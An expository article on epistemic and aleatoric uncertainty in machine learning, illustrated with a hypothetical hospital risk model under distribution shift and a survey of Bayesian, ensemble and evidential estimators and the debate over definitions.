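# Epistemic uncertainty from limited training data, and high-stakes AI decisions under distribution shift

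## Two kinds of uncertainty, small training sets and distribution shift

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true probabilities of the outcomes one wants to predict. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when those probabilities are known exactly, as in a bet on a fair coin. The distinction matters in machine learning, where people fit a model to past examples and then use it on new cases. If the examples are few, or differ from the later cases, the model's predictions can be badly wrong while its confidence in them stays high. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with an image classifier that wrongly labelled a photograph "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty.

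In supervised learning, the usual setting, each example pairs a description x (such as a patient's age and test results) with an outcome y (whether the patient turned out to have a disease). Patients with identical descriptions can have different outcomes, so even the best possible model could only give the true probability of each outcome for that description, written p(y | x). An actual model gives an estimate of these probabilities, called its *predictive distribution*. When the outcome is yes or no, one number, such as a 30% risk, specifies the whole distribution.

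Aleatoric uncertainty lies in p(y | x). Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, trace it to inherent randomness or to a description that omits the information needed to tell two cases apart. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the gap between the model's predictive distribution and p(y | x). Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no way to find out the result of the toss before the coin lands.

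*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) lists five possible causes of the gap. The type of model may be too simple to express the truth. Training may systematically skew the estimates, as techniques that discourage complicated models tend to do. The training examples may be unrepresentative by chance. The random settings from which training starts may affect the result, and the cases met in use may follow a different distribution from the training examples. A small training set makes an unrepresentative sample more likely and the systematic skew stronger.

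The division is much older than machine learning. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the modern idea of probability appeared around 1660 and from the start concerned both degrees of belief and the stable long-run frequencies of devices such as dice. Engineers who assess risk later made the distinction practical. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Whether "reducible" is the right test remains in dispute. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, helped popularise the terms in work on large neural networks. They began with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system had confused the white side of a trailer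 with bright sky. In their view, large image collections remove most epistemic uncertainty, but a model that represents only aleatoric uncertainty cannot flag inputs unlike its training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey then supplied definitions that many later papers cite. Usage is still loose, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) criticises researchers for attaching several different mathematical quantities to each word.

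### Two hospitals

In a hypothetical example, Hospital A has trained a model to estimate the risk that an arriving patient has a certain condition. For simplicity, the model uses only the patient's age group. The training data include 1,000 patients under 80, of whom 300 had the condition, and 10 patients over 80, of whom 3 had it. Hospital B wants to use the model, but half of its patients are over 80. This kind of imbalance is familiar. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Infectious Diseases in Older Adults* describes the underrepresentation of older and frail adults in training data as a critical source of bias.

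In both groups, 30% of the recorded patients had the condition. Bayesian inference can quantify how far to trust each figure. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible true rates before any data, and turns it into a *posterior* by shifting weight towards the rates that make the observed data likely. If the prior is uniform, so that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then k cases among n patients give a posterior with mean m = (k + 1)/(n + 2) and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

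| Group at Hospital A | Patients | With the condition | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Central 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Over 80 | 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

The mean estimates for the two groups are nearly equal. The older group's is slightly higher only because the prior pulls it towards one half, and ten patients are too few to outweigh that pull. But the spread is nine times as wide for the older group, so a true rate of one in two is quite possible for the older patients and very unlikely for the younger ones.

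Each posterior here is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. A model that outputs one probability per patient gives only the mean of that distribution. The probability that the next patient has the condition is the average of the possible rates, weighted by the posterior, and averaging removes the spread of those rates. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin example, complete ignorance about a coin's bias and complete certainty that the coin is fair both give a probability of 1/2 for heads.

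The missing spread matters when the question concerns more than one patient. Among 100 patients over 80, the expected number with the condition is 33. The standard deviation of that number would be about 5 if the true rate were exactly one in three, but it is about 14 because the rate itself is uncertain. For 100 patients under 80, it is about 5 whether or not uncertainty in the rate is included. If the rate among the over-80s is higher than the model's figure, it is higher for all of them, so the error does not average out as more patients are treated. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn of this effect in engineering, where epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another.

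Someone who must act now on one patient, when the harm or benefit depends only on that patient's outcome, needs only the mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often conclude from this that the spread is irrelevant, but reply that a decision-maker can frequently refuse or postpone the decision, or first reduce the uncertainty. For a doctor deciding whether to order another test, it matters a good deal whether the 0.33 rests on ten patients or on a thousand.

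### How the cases can change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as any difference between the joint distributions of x and y in training and in use. They found the literature in disarray, with names such as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points" all used for this general idea. Types of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution changes.

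Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while p(y | x) stays the same. If people over 80 have the same risk at both hospitals, the move from Hospital A to Hospital B is a covariate shift, because only their share of the patients changes, from 1% to 50%. Clinical researchers call this case-mix shift.

Under *conditional shift*, or concept shift, p(y | x) changes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier and more aggressively, so that fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state. Hospital B's older patients might also come mostly from nursing homes and be at higher risk than Hospital A's. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered conditional shift the hardest type of shift that anyone had tackled. They thought a simultaneous change in the mix of inputs and in p(y | x) was impossible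 to solve, and Hospital A's records can't rule out such a change.

In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the condition look the same as before, and so do patients without it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists it alongside the other two. By Bayes' rule, label shift normally changes p(y | x) as well. If an epidemic doubles the overall odds of the condition, it doubles the odds for every description, and a patient whose risk was 30% now has a risk of 46%.

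The *support* of a distribution is the range of inputs it can produce, and a model *extrapolates* when its input falls outside the support of its training data. If Hospital A had recorded nobody over 80, the posterior for that group would be the uniform prior, with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.29. Few models in practice show this uncertainty. For example, a model that fits a straight line through age would extend the line past 80 and give a risk to the same number of decimal places as for anyone else.

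Something similar happened in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*. The researchers trained classifiers on four collections of adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then tested them on healthy children. Below the age of 11, false alarms were more frequent in younger children (a correlation of −0.93), whichever collection the classifier was trained on. Correcting for differences in image contrast did not fix the problem.

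### Why small data and shift compound each other

With unlimited data, covariate shift alone would do little harm. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* that a model fitted to infinitely many patients would recover the correct p(y | x) if the old and new populations overlap. With a finite sample, training favours accuracy where the training cases lie, but accuracy matters where the later cases will lie.

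Suppose the risk in each age group is the same at Hospitals A and B. The model's typical (root-mean-square) error in estimated risk is about 0.019 when averaged over patients like those in Hospital A's data, but about 0.093 at Hospital B, nearly five times as large. The error is larger because half of Hospital B's patients are in the age group that Hospital A learned least about.

Whether a training set is too small also depends on how rare the outcome is. Elayan and colleagues studied Swedish records of 166,394 heart-attack patients, of whom only 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They calculated that a model with just seven predictors needs at least 33,123 patients for an outcome that rare.

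Tests at Hospital A would probably miss the problem. A forecast is a *calibrated probability* if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% forecast occur. If the true rate among the over-80s were 0.55, which the ten recorded patients do not rule out, the model's forecast of 0.33 would be badly calibrated for them at either hospital. But they are only one in a hundred patients at Hospital A, so the average forecast over all patients there would be off by only 0.002, compared with 0.11 at Hospital B.

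The same masking affects *prediction sets*, which are sets or intervals of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. Their *coverage* is the share of cases in which they do. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, an average over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold for (almost) every description x. If the sets contained the true outcome for 91% of the under-80s and none of the over-80s, marginal coverage would still be 90% at Hospital A, but it would be 45.5% at Hospital B. Conformal prediction, the best-known way to build such sets, guarantees only marginal coverage in its basic form.

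A better analysis of the old records cannot close the gap either. Detavernier and De Bock point out that even if a model had learned its training distribution perfectly, nobody could measure how far the new distribution is from it without labelled cases from the new one. The posterior standard deviation of 0.13 accounts for the small number of patients (ten) but not for the possibility that Hospital B's patients are different.

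### What makes a decision high-stakes

*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) reviews research on how people decide when a grave loss is possible but improbable. According to a summary on fs.blog, such decisions could lead to a large loss and are hard to reverse. Kunreuther and colleagues add that they are difficult even for people who use formal decision analysis, because precise probabilities are not available. A doctor at Hospital B with an 85-year-old patient faces such a decision without precise probabilities.

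Medical errors also differ in how much harm they do, since missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. This difference affects which predictions are useful. In one case study in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), when an AI adviser designed to account for it recommended that experts change a diagnosis, the change was almost always from negative to positive.

How often a decision is repeated also matters. An insurer with many thousands of similar policies can tolerate errors that cancel out over the year, but a patient gets one diagnosis and, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe, wants to know how reliable the test is in her particular case.

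Suppose that failing to treat a patient who has the invented condition does four times as much harm as treating one who does not. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.20. The model's estimates are 0.30 for the under-80s and 0.33 for the over-80s, so everybody is treated. The probability that the true rate is below 0.20 is negligible for the under-80s but about 16% for the over-80s. If the over-80s' rate is that low, Hospital B will make the same mistake with half of the people it admits, treating them when their risk is too low to justify it.

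## Deciding whether more data, or different data, would help

A hospital that distrusts its model's forecasts can label more of its own patients' records, get records from somewhere else, or accept the uncertainty and plan around it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call epistemic uncertainty the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty the irreducible part, and Kendall and Gal wrote that enough data can eliminate epistemic uncertainty. This textbook distinction suggests that high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect data and high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to stop.

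The rule works well for Hospital A's patients under 80. If the hospital labels 4,000 of them instead of 1,000, the posterior standard deviation of their rate falls from 0.014 to about 0.007. But only one patient in a hundred is over 80, so the hospital would have to label about 100,000 patients to know the older group's rate as precisely as it already knows the younger group's. If it admitted nobody over 80, it could not reach that precision by labeling any number of its own patients.

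### A case where more of the same never helps

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this last possibility can occur. In the proof, the input X is either 0 or 1, and every training example has X = 0. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X = 0, the label is a fair coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label equals J. The task is to predict the label at X = 1.

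In a hospital, for example, X = 0 could mean that a patient is under 80 and X = 1 that a patient is over 80. J would then be an unknown fact about old age that doesn't affect younger patients. A million records of younger patients contain no information about J, so the forecast for an older patient stays at one half. A single older patient's outcome reveals J, and therefore the outcome of every other older patient.

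Researchers usually measure such uncertainty by its *entropy*. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.693, when p is one half. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) If D is the data already collected and T is the outcome to predict, the standard decomposition is

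H(T | D) = H(T | J, D) + I(J; T | D),

where each term is an average over the datasets that could have arisen. H(T | D) is the total uncertainty about T. H(T | J, D) is what would remain for someone who knew J, and researchers label it aleatoric. I(J; T | D), the *mutual information* between J and T, is the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty. It is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

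In Young's example, the total uncertainty is log 2 and the aleatoric term is zero, so the epistemic term is log 2 however large the training set is. All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the rule that epistemic uncertainty disappears with more training data. This one example is enough to prove that the measure and the rule contradict each other.

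Calibration checks would not expose the problem, because a forecast of one half is correct on average over the two possible values of J, and there are no labelled cases at X = 1 to show which value holds. A few such cases would both expose the problem and solve it.

The example is less artificial if the label at X = 1 differs from J 10% of the time, so that the rate among the over-80s is either 10% or 90%. The aleatoric term is now 0.325 nats and the epistemic term 0.368, and data from X = 0 still change neither. Data from X = 1 reduce the epistemic term quickly. By Young's bound, at most 0.6ᵏ nats of it remain after k cases, so ten cases remove more than 98%. It falls this fast because only two rates are possible and they are far apart. When the rate could be anything from 0 to 1, its standard deviation shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of patients, which is why Hospital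 A's ten older patients leave it at 0.13.

Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to an *acquisition class*, the set of ways someone could collect more data. This gives three categories of uncertainty instead of the usual two.

| Part of the uncertainty | What removes it | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No further cases of any kind | Whether a particular patient with a true risk of 30% has the condition |
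| Sample-reducible epistemic | More cases from the usual source | The exact rate among the under-80s |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Cases from a different source | The rate among the over-80s, if Hospital A admits none |

Let E be the present epistemic uncertainty, E₁ the lowest level reachable with unlimited cases from the usual source, and E₂ the lowest level reachable when other sources are also allowed. The sample-reducible part is E − E₁ and the mechanism-reducible part is E₁ − E₂. In the noiseless example, E and E₁ are both log 2 and E₂ is zero. If E₂ is above zero, some epistemic uncertainty would remain even after using every source on the list. PSUM, a scheme for describing uncertainty in models of engineered systems, allows for this by grading epistemic uncertainty as fully reducible, partially reducible or irreducible (*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, 2026).

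### What one observation is worth

Young also works out how much any new observation Z, from any source, changes the epistemic term. Someone who is going to learn both Z and T can learn them in either order, and ends up with the same information about J:

I(J; Z | D) + I(J; T | D, Z) = I(J; T | D) + I(J; Z | D, T).

Rearranged, this becomes

I(J; T | D) − I(J; T | D, Z) = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | D, T).

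The left side is the reduction in epistemic uncertainty about T. The right side is the information Z gives about J, minus the information Z would still give about J if T were already known. In the noiseless example, an older patient's outcome determines J completely and would add nothing if T were already known, so it reduces uncertainty about T by the full log 2. For a younger patient's outcome, both terms are zero, so uncertainty about T does not fall.

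The difference can also be negative. Young's simplest example is equivalent to two coins under two cups, where J is the first coin and T is the second. Looking at the first coin gives no information about the second, so the uncertainty about the second is all aleatoric. Then someone truthfully reports whether the coins match. The second coin is still as likely to be heads as tails, but looking at the first would now reveal it, so the whole log 2 of uncertainty has moved from the aleatoric term to the epistemic one.

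Ordinary training data can have the same effect. Young takes two Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. They agree between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but differ in how widely their curves swing outside this range. The epistemic uncertainty at x = 4 from not knowing which process is true averaged 0.0115 nats with 2 data points and 0.0145 nats with 32. The extra points contain no direct evidence about which process is true, but they narrow down the curve near the edge of this range. The two processes then give sharper and more distinct predictions at x = 4, so the prediction there depends more on which one is true.

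Young calls such data harmful, which is too strong. If the model's assumptions are right, new data never raise the *total* uncertainty on average, so the forecast at x = 4 does not get worse. The rise in epistemic uncertainty also depends on the definition of J. Here J represents only which process is right, so the formula includes ignorance of the curve itself in aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who also counts that ignorance as epistemic, because it comes from not knowing the true probabilities, would find that epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate.

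The result does provide a test of whether more data from the usual source is helping. If that source carries no information about J, the epistemic term can't fall as the sample grows, so a clear fall is evidence that the extra data is helping. Young compared samples of 2 and 24 points, and the test detected a fall in all ten runs with informative data and in none of the ten with uninformative data. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that more data won't help, because a slow decline also looks flat. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic term, and Young argues that ensembles, the usual tool, do not provide one.

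### When the relevant cases are merely rare

Few real sources exclude the relevant cases altogether. If even a tiny share η of the usual cases is relevant, enough data will eventually remove the uncertainty, and the textbook rule is right in the limit. That limit can be a long way off. With label noise ε, Young proves that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains, on average, as long as

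n η (1 − 2ε)² ≤ 1/2,

where n is the number of training cases. With noise of 0.1 and one relevant case in 10,000, the condition holds up to n = 7,812. After about 7,800 labelled cases, then, at least 0.092 of the original 0.368 nats is left.

Even this understates the difficulty, because a sample of that size has a 46% chance of containing no relevant case. The full 0.368 nats would then remain, so the average remaining uncertainty is at least 46% of its starting value. Ten cases from the right source leave less than 2%. By Young's upper bound, about 128,000 cases from the usual source would guarantee the same. As a rule of thumb, n ordinary cases reduce the uncertainty very little unless the share of relevant cases in the usual source is at least about 1/n.

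### New measurements and new models

Measuring more features of each case can reduce uncertainty, as can collecting more cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when a learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees two. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, states more generally that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, though this changes the problem.

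Suppose a blood test would split Hospital A's younger patients into two equal groups, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 50% risk. The average entropy would fall from 0.61 to 0.51 nats without any new patients. Half of these patients would also fall below the 20% risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. But splitting patients by test result would leave fewer records in each group. The ten patients over 80 would become two groups of about five. If one patient in one group and two in the other had the condition, the standard deviations would be 0.16 and 0.17, up from 0.13. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect this tradeoff in general, because a model with more features needs more data.

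How much randomness further measurement could remove depends on the subject. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only in a model that ignores the microscopic details. But in fundamental physics, some randomness is part of the theory itself, and no richer description would remove it. A hospital will run out of affordable tests long before only that kind of randomness is left.

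Error can also come from the type of model. If risk rises steeply after age 80 and the model can only fit a straight line to age, unlimited data will produce the best straight line but leave the error in place. The remedy is to change the model, however the error is classified. Some researchers call it aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it epistemic because a better type of model would.

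### The dispute over definitions

The natural defence of the textbook rule is that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of the Swahili word fits this reading, since a dictionary would settle what the word means. They also conclude that what counts as reducible depends on what the learner may change.

Young replies that this defence abandons the rule as people state it. If any data may count, the rule adds nothing to the standard measure. If only some data count, one has to specify which, and that leads to the three-way split. Young also argues that the literal rule survives in practice, even if few researchers would defend it. In *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next, systems flag inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for more sampling from the usual source. Researchers validate new estimators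 by showing that the uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this shrinkage built into its formula. This second argument is the more persuasive one. Young acknowledges that others had already distinguished the source of an uncertainty from whether it can be reduced, and claims only the proofs as new.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen avoid the contradiction because they label uncertainty only by whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it. A hospital with no access to outside records might reasonably call its ignorance about patients over 80 aleatoric, then relabel it epistemic once it signs a data-sharing agreement. This is convenient for planning, but it doesn't distinguish a well-understood risk of one half from one that nobody has investigated.

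*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts 2025) collects nine schools of thought on what these terms mean, some of which directly contradict each other. In one of its examples, a learner has concluded that the true probability of an outcome is either 0 or 1, as in Young's noiseless case. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining candidates, it is at its maximum, because the two candidates make opposite predictions. If it means how many candidates remain, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many training cases were nearby.

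A model's division of its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is a poor guide to which data to collect. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. Kirchhof's group recommends starting from the practical task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) supports that advice. In its comparison on a set of labelled images, methods that did well at picking cases to label, or at spotting unfamiliar inputs, were often not the best at estimating the avoidable error on a particular case.

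*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, defines uncertainty in terms of a decision. Someone must choose an action a without knowing a quantity z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures how bad the result is. Their uncertainty is the loss they expect from the action that looks best given their current beliefs. This expected loss is the variance of z if the loss is squared error, and the entropy of z if it is logarithmic. The reducible part is how much new data, collected under a stated policy, would lower the expected loss on average.

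For Hospital A, let z be the true rate among the over-80s, and let the loss be the squared error of the reported rate. The best report is 0.33, and the uncertainty is the posterior variance, 0.017. Labelling the next 100 patients to arrive would reduce this variance by about 7% on average, because only about one of them would be over 80. A policy of labelling 100 patients over 80 instead would reduce it by 89%.

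This account handles Young's example, since a policy that samples only X = 0 has an expected reduction of zero. Its weakness is that the reduction is hard to estimate, because nobody can draw future data from the true process. Bickford Smith and colleagues use the model to simulate those data instead, and they warn that the simulation can be poor when the model was trained on little data. A model trained on little data about people over 80 will also simulate them badly. They add that uncertainty alone does not show whether a model can be trusted, and that someone has to check the model against outside evidence.

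Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, answer that the outside check can be part of the same formula. They let the model generate outcomes and score the true probability as a forecast of them. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the average score is

(m − p)² + Var(r) + average of r(1 − r),

where r is a rate that the model considers possible, m is the mean of those rates and p is the true rate. The variance is the epistemic term, the average of r(1 − r) is the aleatoric term, and (m − p)² is the model's bias. If the true rate among the over-80s were 0.55, the bias would be 0.047, the epistemic term 0.017 and the aleatoric term 0.205. So the bias would be nearly three times the epistemic term, and nobody could calculate it without knowing p.

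Alamri and colleagues use this approach to derive many of the competing measures from different choices of loss, which partly explains why the measures disagree. They also find that the same disagreement among several models counts as epistemic if the plan is to deploy one of them, but becomes part of the aleatoric term if the plan is to deploy their average. But their formula has no term for data that nobody has collected yet. Bickford Smith and colleagues' account is more useful for a hospital with a budget to spend, and Young's split is a good check on whether the proposed policy could work at all.

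### A short procedure

The first step is to identify which cases are missing from the training data. Knowing that there are ten patients over 80 suggests what data to look for, whereas "epistemic uncertainty is high" is too vague to act on. Counting the training cases in each important group is often enough. For models with many inputs, *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) adapts two classical statistical estimators to attribute a prediction's uncertainty either to noisy labels or to a local shortage of data. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) proposes a third category, domain uncertainty, for inputs that may not belong to the population the model was trained on. Estimating it requires a model of the inputs as well as one of the outcomes.

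The next question is which source could supply those cases. Hospital A's future admissions would supply a few, and Hospital B's records would supply many. They would also show whether Hospital B's older patients have a different rate from Hospital A's. But the records are useful only if both hospitals diagnose the condition the same way. If the uncertainty comes from having too little detail about each patient, the right source may be a new test for existing patients.

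Finally, the cost of each relevant case is the cost of one case divided by the share of cases that are relevant. For example, if a labelled record costs $10 at Hospital A, where 1% of patients are over 80, and $50 at Hospital B, where half are, then a hundred more patients over 80 would cost about $100,000 at Hospital A and $10,000 at Hospital B. Hospital B remains cheaper until its records cost $500 each. If Hospital A can identify its older patients before paying for labels, its cost falls to $10 per relevant case, and the limit becomes the number of such patients it has.

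A hundred more patients would reduce the standard deviation for the over-80s from 0.13 to about 0.04. Whether that is worth $10,000 depends on how many treatment decisions it might change. If it would change none, or if the hospital can't get the cases at a price it can afford, the hospital has to accept the uncertainty, even though it is epistemic.

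## Estimating epistemic uncertainty with Bayesian models and ensembles

Hospital A has to use its model while it decides whether to buy records, and it needs to estimate how far off each forecast could be. If age group is the only input, it can compute the exact posterior from patient counts. But a real risk model may have hundreds of inputs, so hardly any two patients have the same values and nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Researchers instead use several approximations, which differ in what they vary and how much computing they need.

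### How the estimators work

A *Gaussian process* puts the prior directly on the curve that relates input to outcome. The modeller chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function giving the covariance between the curve's values at two inputs, so that similar patients get similar values. If the recorded outcomes y carry noise of variance σ², the curve's value at a new input x\* has a normal posterior with

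mean = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*.

K holds the covariances among the training inputs, k\* holds those between the training inputs and x\*, and I is the identity matrix. The variance starts at its prior value and falls further when more training inputs are close to x\*.

Suppose the curve's value is known exactly at age 75 and nowhere else. With a common kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²) for an age difference d, and a length scale ℓ of 10 years, the standard deviation at age 85 is still 80% of its prior value. With a length scale of 30 years, it is 32%. The modeler has to choose the length scale or fit it to younger patients, and its value largely determines how uncertain the model is about older ones. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training cases, so it is quick for a thousand cases but impractical for a hundred thousand.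 Yes-or-no outcomes need a further approximation.

A *Bayesian neural network* has a prior on the network's weights w, and the posterior is p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). To make a forecast, one draws many settings of the weights from the posterior, which is the hard part, and averages their predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a walk that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability, but it requires a great many passes through the data. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often a separate normal distribution for each weight. The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and puts a normal distribution around its final weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss curves there. These last two methods need far less computation, but they often describe the neighbourhood of only one good solution, as Jiménez and colleagues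 point out.

*Monte Carlo dropout* takes even less compute. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time. Running the network fifty times on the same patient then gives fifty predictions, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. This takes only one training run, but the spread depends on a dropout rate chosen in advance.

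A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The members' disagreement is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Computation grows in proportion to the number of members, so most ensembles have only five to ten, according to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Sharing most layers among the members takes less computation. A *bootstrap* ensemble also gives each member its own random resample of the training cases.

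An *evidential network* outputs the second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no outcome, it produces the parameters of a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has mean α/(α + β). The sum α + β works like a count of cases. Hospital A's posterior is Beta(301, 701) for the under-80s and Beta(4, 8) for the over-80s. An evidential network ought to produce numbers like these after one training run, with a single pass per patient.

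A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as possible, without weights. One way to build one is to use many priors at once. If each prior counts as two extra patients, and the priors cover every mixture of outcomes for those two, the risk for the over-80s lies between 3/12 and 5/12, or 0.25 to 0.42, and the risk for the under-80s between 0.299 and 0.301. With no patients at all, the interval is 0 to 1, which distinguishes ignorance from a well-established risk of one half. Another way is to take the range of an ensemble's predictions. Calculating with sets is harder than with single distributions, and Jiménez and colleagues note that credal sets are not yet fully established in mainstream machine learning.

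### Splitting the total into two parts

An ensemble, a dropout network and a Bayesian network all end with a list of predicted probabilities for the same patient. The entropy decomposition from the previous section then becomes simple arithmetic. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. The variance decomposition works the same way. If r is a member's predicted risk and m the average of those risks,

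m(1 − m) = average of r(1 − r) + Var(r).

When the outcome is a quantity such as length of stay, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their predicted means.

Two ensembles with two members each show the difference. Entropies here are in bits, which use logarithms to base 2.

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
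|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both ensembles forecast 50%. Learning which member is right would remove about half of the uncertainty in the first ensemble but, judging from its members' forecasts, none in the second.

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that the entropy terms measure what people want them to measure. If the posterior is uniform from 0 to 1, which usually represents complete ignorance, the epistemic term is only 0.28 bits and the aleatoric term is 0.72. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner is sure that the rate is either 0 or 1, even though that learner has ruled out every rate in between. The epistemic term also differs between two uniform distributions of equal width: it is 0.04 bits for 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 for 0.45 to 0.85.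 Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information, the epistemic term, measures conflict among the candidate predictions more than ignorance. Variance is the same for both intervals, but it is also largest when the learner is sure that the rate is either 0 or 1.

At Hospital A, the epistemic term is 0.057 bits for the over-80s and 0.0007 bits for the under-80s. It is correctly larger for the older group, but it is only 6% of that group's total, which is strangely little given that the group's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.61. The term correctly measures how much knowing the true rate would help someone predict a single patient's outcome. The posterior's standard deviation or an interval is a better measure of how wrong the hospital's estimated rate might be.

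A second objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A learner with no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, however random the outcomes are. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as data accumulated, although they should have stayed constant because the photographs had become no less ambiguous.

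### How bias ends up labelled as noise

Apart from distribution shift, the sources of epistemic uncertainty that Jiménez and colleagues list affect a model's error in two ways. *Approximation error* (too simple a type of model) and *estimation bias* (systematic skew from training) move the average prediction away from the correct value. *Data uncertainty* (an unrepresentative sample) and *procedural uncertainty* (random settings in training) make predictions vary around that average. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reflect only this variation, because a bias they all share doesn't change how much they disagree.

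The bias does not vanish from the accounts. Suppose a network outputs a mean f̂ and a noise variance v for each input, and training minimises the average of

(y − f̂)²/(2v) + (log v)/2.

For a given predicted mean f̂, the best predicted variance v is the average squared error, which equals σ² + (f − f̂)², where f is the true mean and σ² the true noise variance. If the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the network will learn a noise variance of 5. Four fifths of this "aleatoric" uncertainty then comes from the error in the predicted mean. Similar errors occur with yes-or-no outcomes. If half of a group has a 90% risk and the other half a 10% risk, and the model is too simple to tell them apart, every ensemble member predicts 0.5 and the full one bit of entropy counts as aleatoric.

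To measure the effect, Jiménez's group generated data from a known curve, y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise of variance x⁴, with x between 0 and 1. The curve wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and becomes smooth and noisy on the right. A good estimator should give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right. A deep ensemble of ten members missed the curve on the left, where it estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty. With more data, its members' predictions became more similar, but the bias in that region persisted.

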